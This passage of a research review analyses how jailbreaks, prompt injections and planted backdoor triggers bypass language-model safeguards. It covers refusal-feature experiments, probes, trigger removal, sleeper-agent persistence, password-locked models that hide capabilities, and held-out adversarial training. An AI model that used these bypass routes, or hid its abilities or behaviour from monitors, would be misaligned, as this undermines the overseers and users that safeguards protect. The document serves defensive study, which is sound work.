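A more serious limitation is that Conley and Chang, unlike Broomfield and colleagues, did not compare matched versions of the same requests. The single-turn and multi-turn sets were separate collections, and Cisco's team had chosen prompts partly because they tended to succeed. Some of the gap between the two columns may therefore come from differences in topic or disguise. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add.

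A long conversation can also give an attacker more chances. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a tester counts success at any turn, the result should be compared with that of a single-turn attacker who gets the same number of tries. If each single prompt to GPT-5.4 succeeded independently with probability 2.74%, ten tries would produce at least one success with probability $1-(1-0.0274)^{10}$, or about 24%, nearly the same as its multi-turn rate. Repetition alone could produce a gap of this size, although real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Repetition could not explain why the rates for the Nova models fell.

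Other studies suggest that the conversation itself can make unsafe behavior more or less likely. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. With a guardrail in place, four-turn conversations raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points over independent attempts in all three models. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies at similar rates in the first turn, 34.8% and 31.8%. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude's had fallen to 4.1%.

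One possible reason is that a longer conversation gives the model more evidence about the user's intentions. Claude explicitly identified the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. Some late-turn results are less reliable because one of the attacker models was also a Claude model, and by the fourth turn it refused to write the attack 54% of the time.

An average over many attacks can also hide which attacks cause a multi-turn effect. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could make AI agents send payments without permission. At the middle difficulty levels, attacks based on forged data succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The rates for the other attack families hardly changed. A developer who saw only the overall increase might try to make the agent resist attacks in all long conversations, even though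 checking one kind of data would have stopped most of the extra attacks.

### The case for a shared mechanism

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks that look very different to a reader have the same effect inside a model. They argue that these attacks succeed by suppressing a single feature that marks a request as harmful.

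They calculated this feature the same way as a refusal direction, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. They then applied four attack methods to 400 harmful requests. Two methods search automatically for effective text, one has another model rewrite the request, and one uses disguises that people wrote.

For each method $A$, they took the set $D$ of requests on which it succeeded and measured the average change in activations:

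$$s_A = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h(A(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for the original request and $h(A(x))$ is the activation for its disguised version. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the change from $h(x)$ to $h(A(x))$ pointed partly opposite to the harm feature for all four methods, much more than expected by chance, so each method moved harmful requests towards harmless ones.

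To test whether this movement mattered, Yu and colleagues let the attacks run but reset the feature to its average value for the undisguised requests:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + \bar r$$

The first two terms ablate the feature, and the last, $\bar r$, restores it to its average level in the original requests. After this change, all four methods almost stopped working in all three models.

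The result shows that these attacks leave the later steps of refusal working, since the model refuses again once the signal returns. It is weaker evidence about how the attacks remove the signal. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse even a harmless request, so resetting the feature might stop an attack that worked in some other way. The measured shifts make this less likely for the four methods tested, but none of them relies mainly on translation, encoding or a long conversation.

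The feature also combines harm and refusal, so an attack could lower it by making a request look harmless. An attack could also lower it by weakening refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks do.

### The case for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probes included linear probes, which use a single direction, and small neural networks, which can detect more complex patterns.

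When the training and test data covered the same attack methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70%, where guessing gives 50%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for Mistral's model transferred better. Kirch and colleagues say that model had no explicit safety training, and the typical attack method worked on it far more often than on the others.

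If every attack had succeeded by changing one easily measured feature in the same way, a probe trained on nine methods should have detected success with the tenth. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods use different features, but acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

The poor transfer could have other causes. Some methods work much better than others, so a probe might learn to recognise the method and predict its usual result. This shortcut would fail on a new method even if the mechanism were the same. Some of the tests must also have been small, because the best method against Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300.

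In another experiment, they used the probes to push activations towards predicted success or failure while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The most effective pushes towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushes towards failure reduced it. These requests were undisguised, so at least some of what the probes had learned was not specific to any of the 35 disguises.

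### Probes for prompt injection

Probes can transfer very well when they have a different task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process, such as a web page a user wants summarised. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect whether an input contained such instructions and another to predict whether the model would follow them. Both probes measure how each attention head divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside material.

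To test transfer, they trained a separate presence probe on each of six attack types and tested it on all six, using Qwen3-8B. They repeated this in four settings with different tasks, and every combination gave an AUROC of 1.000. Since no probe could improve on that, they also compared log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Probes trained on a mixture of all six types had the lowest log-loss, so their probabilities were the most accurate.

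The test may have been too easy, though. Every attack in the six groups ended with the same fixed sentence, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the effect of that sentence. Every attack was also designed to make the model output only a particular piece of text. The results do not show that the probes would detect a subtler instruction.

The presence score, which detects injections, was also poor at predicting whether the model would obey them. On inputs that all contained injections, its AUROC averaged only 0.707 over six models, while the success probe, which was trained to make this prediction, reached 0.953. The two probes relied on largely different attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task, and the success probe typically used 100 to 300.

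The transfer test covered only the presence probe, so it does not contradict Kirch and colleagues, whose probes had the harder task of predicting whether an unfamiliar attack would succeed.

### How all of these results could be true

An attack succeeds only if the model understands the request, does not refuse it, and is able to answer it. Kirch and colleagues used a judge that did not count vague or incoherent replies as successes, so their failed attempts could include both refusals and misunderstandings. The proportions probably varied between methods.

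This could prevent transfer. Suppose that role-play and encoding each succeed on 50 of 100 requests. All 50 role-play failures are refusals, but the 50 encoding failures occur because the model misreads the requests rather than refusing them. A probe trained on role-play can predict success perfectly by detecting a refusal signal. That signal is absent on the encoded requests, so the probe predicts success every time and is right only half the time.

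In this case, both attacks succeed only when the refusal signal is low, and restoring the signal would stop both, as Yu and colleagues found for their four methods. Yet a probe trained to predict the success of one attack does not transfer to the other, as Kirch and colleagues found. The probe could even do worse than guessing if the encoded requests that the model decodes best also produce slightly more of the signal, though too little for a refusal. It may then predict failure for exactly the requests that succeed.

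The two studies also compared different groups. Yu and colleagues compared only successful disguised requests with their originals, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful disguised requests with unsuccessful ones. Disguises could lower the refusal signal whether or not they succeed, making the average change look the same for every method, while something specific to each method determines which attempts succeed.

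The experiments with matched requests also suggest that a refusal signal can be weak for several reasons. When a request is in Zulu, the model seems to lose the information that it is harmful. In Hindi, the model seems to keep that information, but it has too little effect on refusal. When a model has to reply with a single letter, choosing the letter competes with refusing. Bypasses may therefore be more alike in their effect on refusal than in how they produce it. This fits the earlier evidence that the later steps of refusal are partly shared.

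If so, teaching a model to recognise harm in Zulu may not help it refuse harmful multiple-choice requests, but strengthening its response to a weak refusal signal might help with both Hindi and multiple choice. A monitor that reads the harm signal could catch the Hindi requests but would miss many of the Zulu ones.

Researchers could test this account by recording, for each attempt, whether the model's activations mark the request as harmful, whether the model refuses, and whether it understands the request. They could then train a separate probe for each and test them on attack types left out of training. If the harm and refusal probes transferred but the comprehension probe did not, differences in comprehension would explain much of the disagreement. If the refusal probe also failed, the case for a shared mechanism would be much weaker.

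## Experiments with planted triggers

Planted triggers allow a cleaner test of shared mechanisms than natural bypasses do, because the experimenter knows all of them. After training a model to ignore one trigger phrase, the experimenter can check whether each of the others still works.

### Removing one of eight triggers

Bouger and colleagues studied six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a fixed sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel", and each had its own harmless effect on the text that followed:

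- two language triggers switched the text to French or German
- two sentiment triggers made it describe a good or a bad situation
- two case triggers put it in capitals or in lower case
- two fixed-sentence triggers produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"

To plant a trigger, the researchers cut passages of web text after 25 to 50 words, inserted the three words and followed them with the chosen behaviour. To remove it, they inserted the same words into fresh passages but kept the original continuation, which taught the model to carry on as if the words were not there. Only 1% of the training passages contained the trigger, and 20 training steps were enough. A control run used the same kind of passages without triggers.

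They removed each trigger from a separate copy of the model and then tested all eight on 1,000 new passages. Llama 3.1 8B showed this pattern:

| Trigger removed | Effect on the French trigger | Effect on the fixed-sentence triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None (control run) | None | None |
| French | Suppressed | Almost none |
| German | Suppressed | Almost none |
| Capitals or lower case | Suppressed | Almost none |
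| Good or bad situation | Small | Almost none |
| Bob or Alice sentence | Small or almost none | Own trigger suppressed, unequal effect on the other |

The control run left the triggers working, so extra training on ordinary text does not explain the transfer. Most of the transfer was mutual. For example, removing a language trigger also suppressed case triggers, and vice versa.

The two fixed-sentence triggers were the exception in every model. They still worked after the other kinds were removed, with an average success rate near 100%, but removing one of them weakened some of the other triggers. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these two triggers rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism, so that removing it would disturb components other triggers need, but removing another trigger would not disturb enough of it to stop it working.

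The Gaperon models show that triggers can affect each other even if the model learned them at different times. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German triggers during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language trigger also removed the other. Removing the language triggers weakened the later lower-case trigger, and vice versa.

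Transfer also increased when more of the passages contained the trigger and when each training step changed the weights more. At the standard settings, the removals did little damage to Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores on three general tests stayed within 1.2 points of the control run's.

### Comparing two removals inside the model

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one trigger suppresses another when both removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they defined the Cross Activation Shift Distance. For the French trigger, the calculation goes as follows:

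1. Run the model on passages that end with the French trigger, before and after removing that trigger. Record the output of every component at the last token.
2. For each component, calculate the cosine distance between the two outputs, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and average it over the passages. The resulting list of numbers is the reference profile.
3. Repeat both steps with the same passages and a model from which a different trigger, such as the German one, has gone.
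4. Subtract one profile from the other, component by component, and add up the sizes of the differences.

In symbols, the distance between removing trigger $b'$ and removing trigger $b$ is

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b} \right|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the components and both profiles come from passages that end with trigger $b$.

Suppose a model has only three components, and removing the French trigger shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If removing the German trigger shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.2. If removing the Bob trigger shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0, its distance from the French shifts is 0.9, so removing the Bob trigger should affect the French trigger less than removing the German trigger does.

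The real distances followed the transfer closely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French trigger were those with a distance below about 300. The trigger usually kept working as the distance shrank and then failed abruptly, as if the change had to reach a threshold.

Across all triggers and training steps, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was 0.88 to 0.96 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distance and the success rate always rise and fall together. The choice of formula matters more than Bouger and colleagues suggest. When they measured each component's shift by straight-line distance instead of cosine distance, the correlation for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

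Even a high correlation does not show that similar changes cause the transfer. The researchers measured the shifts at the last token, where the model is about to choose its next word. Any training that stops the French trigger from working changes that word from French to English, so it tends to shift the activations there much as the reference removal did. A small distance may therefore result from successful transfer.

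The measure also compares only how far each component moved, so two removals could push a component equally far in different directions and still have a distance of zero. Bouger and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy for similarity.

### Different behaviours, similar triggers

Each of the eight triggers was three odd words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to ignore one such string may teach it to ignore others that look similar. The control run can't rule this out because its passages contained no odd strings. A better control would use three uncommon words that had never been a trigger.

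Two results count against this explanation. A general habit of ignoring odd words should have weakened the fixed-sentence triggers too, unless the model had learned them unusually well. Bouger and colleagues also replaced the trigger for good situations with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one. Some transfer therefore occurred between triggers of different forms, though they tested only one pair.

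A more serious limit for the study of safeguards is that each trigger set off a different behaviour, whereas with refusal many inputs lead to the same one. Triggers for the same behaviour might show more transfer, because they probably share the steps that produce it, or less, because a model can learn to ignore one phrase without changing those steps.

### Several triggers for one behaviour

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to mislabel any text that contained one of three triggers, "James Bond", "Martin King" or "Paris France". For example, a model would label a positive film review "negative". In Llama 3.2 3B, each trigger produced the wrong label 88–91% of the time in the model trained on all three, almost exactly as often as in a model trained on that trigger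 alone. A name that was not a trigger produced the wrong label about 20% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's activation space. The result is consistent with that explanation, but triggers that feed into a shared mechanism could work together just as well.

A second experiment gives better evidence about what triggers share. In a model trained with "James Bond" as its only trigger, the word "James" alone produced the wrong label 43% of the time. The researchers then added triggers built from words that the model represents in similar ways, such as "Jim Bar", and the rate for "James" rose to 71%. Adding triggers built from less similar words left it at 43%. The rate for the full phrase "James Bond" hardly rose in either case. Similar triggers seem to strengthen a shared representation, while less similar ones seem to have little effect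 on each other.

These experiments added triggers, and the closest evidence on removal comes from other kinds of model. In *concept erasure*, a developer tries to make a generative model unable to produce some content, such as a celebrity's likeness. *Erased but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that links an unusual word to the content before the erasure. Current erasure methods often block only the obvious prompt, so the planted word can still bring the content back.

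In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in image classifiers. They planted a pattern that made a classifier give the same wrong label to any picture containing it, then applied defences that reduced the pattern's success rate to chance. Other patterns that they had not planted still produced the wrong label more than 90% of the time.

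To find those patterns, Abad and colleagues computed a backdoor direction from pictures with and without the trigger, in the same way as a refusal direction. They then searched for small changes to each picture that produced the target label and moved the activations along this direction. They argue that the new patterns set off the original backdoor, which the defences had left in place.

This is hard to distinguish from an ordinary attack. A search over tiny changes can often fool a classifier that has no backdoor, as in the experiments with adversarial training. Abad and colleagues point out that a standard attack moved along the backdoor direction without aiming for it. But they also found that moving along this direction mainly raises the score of the target label, so many changes that produce that label would probably also move along it. The experiment still shows that a low success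 rate for the known trigger is poor evidence that a classifier is safe.

### Models with several passwords

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found much broader transfer in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The locked models stood in for a system that hides what it can do, and the researchers tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

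In one version, each subject had its own password. The subjects were areas of mathematics, levels of difficulty, groups of school and university subjects, or programming and mathematics, depending on the experiment. The researchers then trained the model on 512 good answers from a single subject, with no password in the prompts. This usually restored performance in the other subjects as much as training on a mixture of all the subjects did. Transfer was less consistent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

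This may be partly because the separate locks were weaker. Compared with models with one password, models with several did better when no password was given and worse when one was, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "give the right answer" remained more prominent in the model than "give the right answer in biology", even though they had tried to make the narrower rule stand out.

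This result may differ from the concept-erasure result because of what the training changed. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the behaviour that all the passwords unlocked, which was answering well, rather than teaching the model to ignore a password. The model then answered well across subjects. The erasure methods seem to have blocked one route to the content but left another open.

This kind of lock resembles a safeguard, because the model can give an answer but withholds it. If refusal works similarly, training a model to answer one type of question it refuses could weaken its refusal of other types. However, Greenblatt and colleagues added their locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. In a toy experiment, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

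None of these experiments includes the most direct test, which would be to plant several unrelated triggers for the same behaviour in a language model, remove them one at a time and check whether the others still work.

### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave maliciously when they saw a trigger, then gave them safety training. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts. This result became the standard example of training failing to remove a learned behaviour.

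This result is consistent with the transfer that Bouger and colleagues found, because they included a known trigger in the removal data, which a developer facing a hidden trigger cannot do. Their control run, which had no trigger in its data, also left the planted behaviours in place, though it lasted only 20 steps. Together, the results suggest that removal training can affect other triggers if its data includes one trigger, but may have no effect if it includes none.

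Some planted behaviour is less durable. Training models to talk like pirates, without showing them the trigger, has removed the planted behaviour from many of them, including many replications of Hubinger and colleagues' models. Behaviour learned by adjusting all of a model's weights tends to last longer than behaviour learned through a small set of added weights. A repair that works on a planted trigger may therefore succeed because the planted behaviour was fragile, so researchers need to compare the repair with unrelated training of the same length.

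A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common repairs for a badly behaved model can suppress the behaviour in general but leave it active in particular contexts, which then work like backdoor triggers. A tester who never recreated those contexts would conclude that the repair had worked.

A trigger's measured success rate can also fall while the trigger still controls the output. Some methods try to remove a trigger by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the planted reply less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it. *Don't Shift the Trigger* found that this can redirect the trigger so that a classifier gives a different wrong label, which lowers the success rate for the original label. Bouger and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it trains the model towards the normal continuation.

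Developers do not know which triggers an attacker has planted, so Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant some of their own and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested a defence of this kind on models including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It planted known triggers, then retrained each model to give harmless replies to them, which also overwrote the replies to the hidden triggers. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%.

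Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could evade this defence by designing triggers whose removal requires unusual changes to the model. Their fixed-sentence triggers survived almost every removal of a different trigger, even though they were not designed to.

### How a trigger reaches the model's own circuits

Two studies of the Gaperon models traced how a trigger makes the models switch language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved. They gave the model an English passage with a fake trigger, then replaced one head's output with its output from runs with the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar test, with French and English passages and no trigger, to find the heads that normally track a text's language.

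Across three model sizes, the tests shared three to six of their top ten heads. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43, while two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The heads for the French and German triggers also overlapped, which may explain why removing one of these triggers from Gaperon removed the other.

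The evidence that the shared heads matter is stronger for German than for French. Switching them off made the models much worse at predicting German continuations but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think French is close to a default for Gaperon because so much of its training text was French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They found three stages:

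- In the early layers, many attention heads combine the trigger's three words into a signal at the last token. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
- In the middle and later layers, the signal persists in a form that probes for French do not recognise. For much of this stretch, they classify the text as English.
- In the last layer, a block that processes each token separately turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

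The early stage does not require the exact phrase. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six orders of its words, and 70% when the words were fully reversed. Scrambling the pieces within the words mostly disabled it. Several inputs therefore produced the same behaviour, even though only one trigger was planted.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. This description is less certain than the failure of the probes, because the normal direction was poorly defined in many of those layers. But the signal was clearly present, since corrupting the last token's activation at any layer stopped the trigger. At the final layer this result is unavoidable, because the model chooses its next word from that activation. In earlier layers the result shows that the signal had no other working route.

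The two studies are consistent if the trigger enters the model through its own pathway but then activates components that the model also uses for ordinary French. The evidence on refusal pointed to a similar arrangement. However, the comparison covers only one model family and harmless triggers, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

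The layout also makes a broad repair difficult. A monitor that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this trigger. Blocking the early stage would probably affect little else, but a developer would have to know the trigger to find that stage. Blocking the shared last stage could stop other triggers that use it, but it might also damage the model's ordinary French.

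## Training on some attacks and testing on others

Experimenters know every trigger they plant, but nobody has a complete list of natural bypasses. Researchers therefore train a model on some families of attacks, hold out others, and compare how often the held-out attacks succeed before and after training. If they succeed less often, the training has helped protect against attacks it did not include.

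The weakness of this design is that researchers can define "held out" narrowly or broadly. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests written in one cipher. Testing it on a second cipher shows whether it has learned to handle encoded text in general, while testing it on a persuasive appeal in plain English measures much broader generalization. A paper could report success on either test as success against an unseen attack. Attacks with different names may also be similar, because two programs that search for bypasses in unrelated ways may both end up presenting the request as part of a story.

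How hard the test is also depends on whether the harmful requests behind the attacks appear in the training data, and on whether the tester replays saved prompts or lets the attacker run again and adapt to the repaired model.

### Attacks discovered by reinforcement learning

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker rewrote harmful requests, and the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse the rewrites. The attacker saw no examples of known bypasses. Its instructions asked only for a rewrite that kept the original intent, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the rewrites that worked:

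$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}, \qquad S_{\text{bypass}} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it answers, while $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 0 to 1. $I_{\text{intent}}$ rates how well the answer fulfils the original harmful request. Multiplying the bypass and intent scores stops the attacker from getting a high reward by asking for something harmless. A rewrite with a bypass score of 0.9 and an intent score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.5.

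The defender trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had worked. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal of the rewrites from 0% to only 48%. The algorithm learns by comparing several replies to the same prompt, and the model's replies were usually all refusals or all answers, which left little to compare. The researchers collected the best refusals the model had produced and filled the gaps with synthetic ones. They then fine-tuned the model on these, along with refusals of the plain requests and helpful answers to ordinary questions from Alpaca.

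The defender was tested on five families of attacks held out of its training. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies, and TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. AutoDAN mutates prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. The translation attack puts requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. Each reply received a harmfulness score from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a fully specific and convincing answer. Across all five families and two collections of 100 requests, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43%.

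For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with saved PAIR prompts in place of the discovered attacks. The average reduction was then 29%. The table gives the scores for each family, averaged over the two collections:

| Attack family | Before training | Trained on discovered attacks | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 (−24%) | 0.138 (−79%) |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.270 (−50%) | 0.478 (−11%) |
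| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.216 (−62%) | 0.457 (−19%) |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.270 (−52%) | 0.535 (−4%) |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 (+48%) | 0.103 (+56%) |

The averages of 43% and 29% understate the difference in transfer because they include PAIR, which the second model had trained on. Across the other four families, the reductions were 51% and 9%.

Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning discovers basic techniques that many attacks share. Their comparison shows that one narrow family of attacks is a poor training set, but it doesn't show that the discovery process caused the better results. They did not test a training set of the same size drawn from several known families, which might have worked equally well.

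It is also unclear how new the held-out families were. The attacker settled on framings such as fiction and role-play, and the paper argues that the same framings recur in AutoDAN, PAP and TAP. If so, the defender had already seen the framings these attacks use. Translation had the least in common with the training data, and the defender's average score on it got worse. Training on PAIR gave little protection against TAP, even though the two share a search method.

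PAIR remained effective when it could adapt to the defender. On JailbreakBench, one of the two collections, the defender refused 11% of PAIR's attacks both before and after training. The score fell only because the answers became less specific and convincing. JailbreakBench's standard test instead replays PAIR prompts developed against other models, and none of these succeeded against the defender. The two tests used different judges, but a tester who only replayed the saved prompts would probably have concluded that PAIR no longer worked.

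After training, the average score for translated requests on JailbreakBench rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which the paper calls a minor increase. But refusals fell from 92% to 77%, so the model answered 23 of the 100 requests instead of 8. Dividing the average score by the share of requests answered gives about 0.5 per answer both before and after training, so the answers were as harmful as before, but there were almost three times as many. The defender trained on PAIR deteriorated by a similar amount, which suggests that fine-tuning in general caused the increase, rather than the discovered attacks. On BeaverTails, the other collection, refusal of translated requests rose from 54% to 69%.

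Two more rounds of attack and defence increased the average reduction to 66% and then 76%. By the third round, PAIR's score was 63% lower than at the start, but the score for translated JailbreakBench requests was still 0.104. One appendix lists JailbreakBench among the sources of the attacker's training requests, so some of the requests in these tests may not have been new to the defender.

### When plain harmful requests are enough

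CHASE suggests that a safeguard needs varied attacks in its training data. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), Obidov, Yu and colleagues found strong transfer from training on undisguised harmful requests.

Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects a fifth of the attention heads and learns to turn the output of each one up or down while the model reads the prompt. The multiplier for a head is

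$$\alpha = e^{(\ln 5)\tanh z}$$

where $z$ is a score computed from the head's own activations at each token. The multiplier can therefore range from 1/5 to 5. Training selects the heads and learns how to compute their scores at the same time. The researchers used only 30 examples, half of them harmless.

They tested five chat models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on nine kinds of harmful prompt. These were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, PAIR, and six kinds of text string that a program had optimised to defeat refusal. The table averages the results over the five models:

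| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary harmless prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| 15 optimised strings | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

On average, training on a mixture of three kinds of example had no advantage over training on one. But six of the nine test categories are optimised strings, so the average mostly measures resistance to them. For the models trained on the mixture, five of the six supposedly unseen attacks were closely related to one they had trained on.

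The models trained on plain requests faced a stricter test, because every disguise was new to them. They rejected about 94% of both the human-written jailbreaks (up from 57%) and the PAIR prompts (up from 49%), which is good evidence that protection transfers to other families. As with CHASE, protection was weaker when the attacker could adapt. When PAIR refined its prompts against the repaired models, they rejected 82%, so PAIR succeeded about three times as often as it did with prompts not adapted to the repair.

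These figures cannot be compared directly with those from CHASE. Before any repair, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 71% of the PAIR prompts in Obidov and colleagues' test but refused only 8–11% in Markasserithodi and colleagues' test. The two teams judged replies differently, and the model probably also faced a much stronger version of the attack in the second test. Obidov and colleagues did not test attacks that use translation, encoding or long conversations, so their results do not show that plain requests are enough against attacks that hide a request's meaning or spread it over several messages.

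Training on plain requests may work because it strengthens refusal behavior these models had already learned. This would fit the view that different bypasses act on the same mechanism, at least for the families tested.

### Safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) give further evidence in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* that models can recognise more attacks than they refuse. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained and trained it on 5,000 plain harmful requests with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The model then refused nearly all plain harmful requests but answered many disguised ones.

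They next sampled several replies to each disguised request and counted the attack as successful only if none of the replies was safe. This is the reverse of the usual test with repeated attempts. The table shows attack success rates for the model's most likely reply alone and for 8 or 64 samples. The last column shows the rate for the most likely reply after a different kind of training, which taught the model to reason about each request.

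| Attack family | Most likely reply | 8 samples | 64 samples | Most likely reply after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge to handle these attacks but that refusal training does not make it use that knowledge consistently. The sampling result alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that sometimes refused at random would also do well on the test. If it refused 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent replies would be a refusal in 96% of cases. Sampling replies to harmless requests in unusual forms would help to show whether the refusals come from knowledge or chance.

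The results of the reasoning training are more convincing. Wang and colleagues used the same plain harmful requests but replaced the short refusals with worked reasoning. Each reply contains a step-by-step analysis of the request, a reflection on whether that reasoning is safe, a safety score for it and a decision, based on the score, about whether to refuse. Attack success rates fell sharply for all four held-out families. The training data contained no new attacks, so the change in the replies must have caused the improvement.

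Reasoning training reduced the success rate of PAIR, a held-out attack, from 96% to 68%. The researchers then noticed that most of the successful prompts invented a role or a scenario, and they added an instruction about this when running the model, after which the rate fell to 14%. The instruction is a useful fix, but the 14% is not a held-out result because the researchers based the instruction on PAIR's successful prompts.

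Training on plain requests with ordinary refusals did not transfer as well here as it did for Obidov and colleagues. Increasing the training data from 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful examples to the full set lowered the success rate of past-tense requests from 66% to 50%, but raised the rate for jailbreak templates from 31.5% to 45.5% and for persuasion from 84% to 92%. The larger set also contained a higher proportion of helpful examples, which may explain part of the increases.

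The two studies' results may differ because Obidov and colleagues adjusted chat models that already resisted most of the attacks, while Wang and colleagues tried to create refusal from scratch. Training on plain requests may be enough to strengthen an existing broad safeguard but not to build one.

### Reasoning about a whole conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far. It then scores a harmless and a harmful interpretation of what the user wants, rates the overall risk from 1 to 5, and chooses to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.

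After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 4,000 conversations from five attack families and 3,000 harmless conversations, the average attack success rate fell from 79% to about 13% for those five families. For two families left out of training, it fell from 65% to about 20%.

Foot-in-the-Door, one of the held-out families, gradually escalates the user's requests. The paper describes Crescendo, a training family, the same way, and gradual escalation is also on the list of signs the model learned to look for. Results on Foot-in-the-Door are therefore better evidence of transfer to a variant of a known attack than to a new family.

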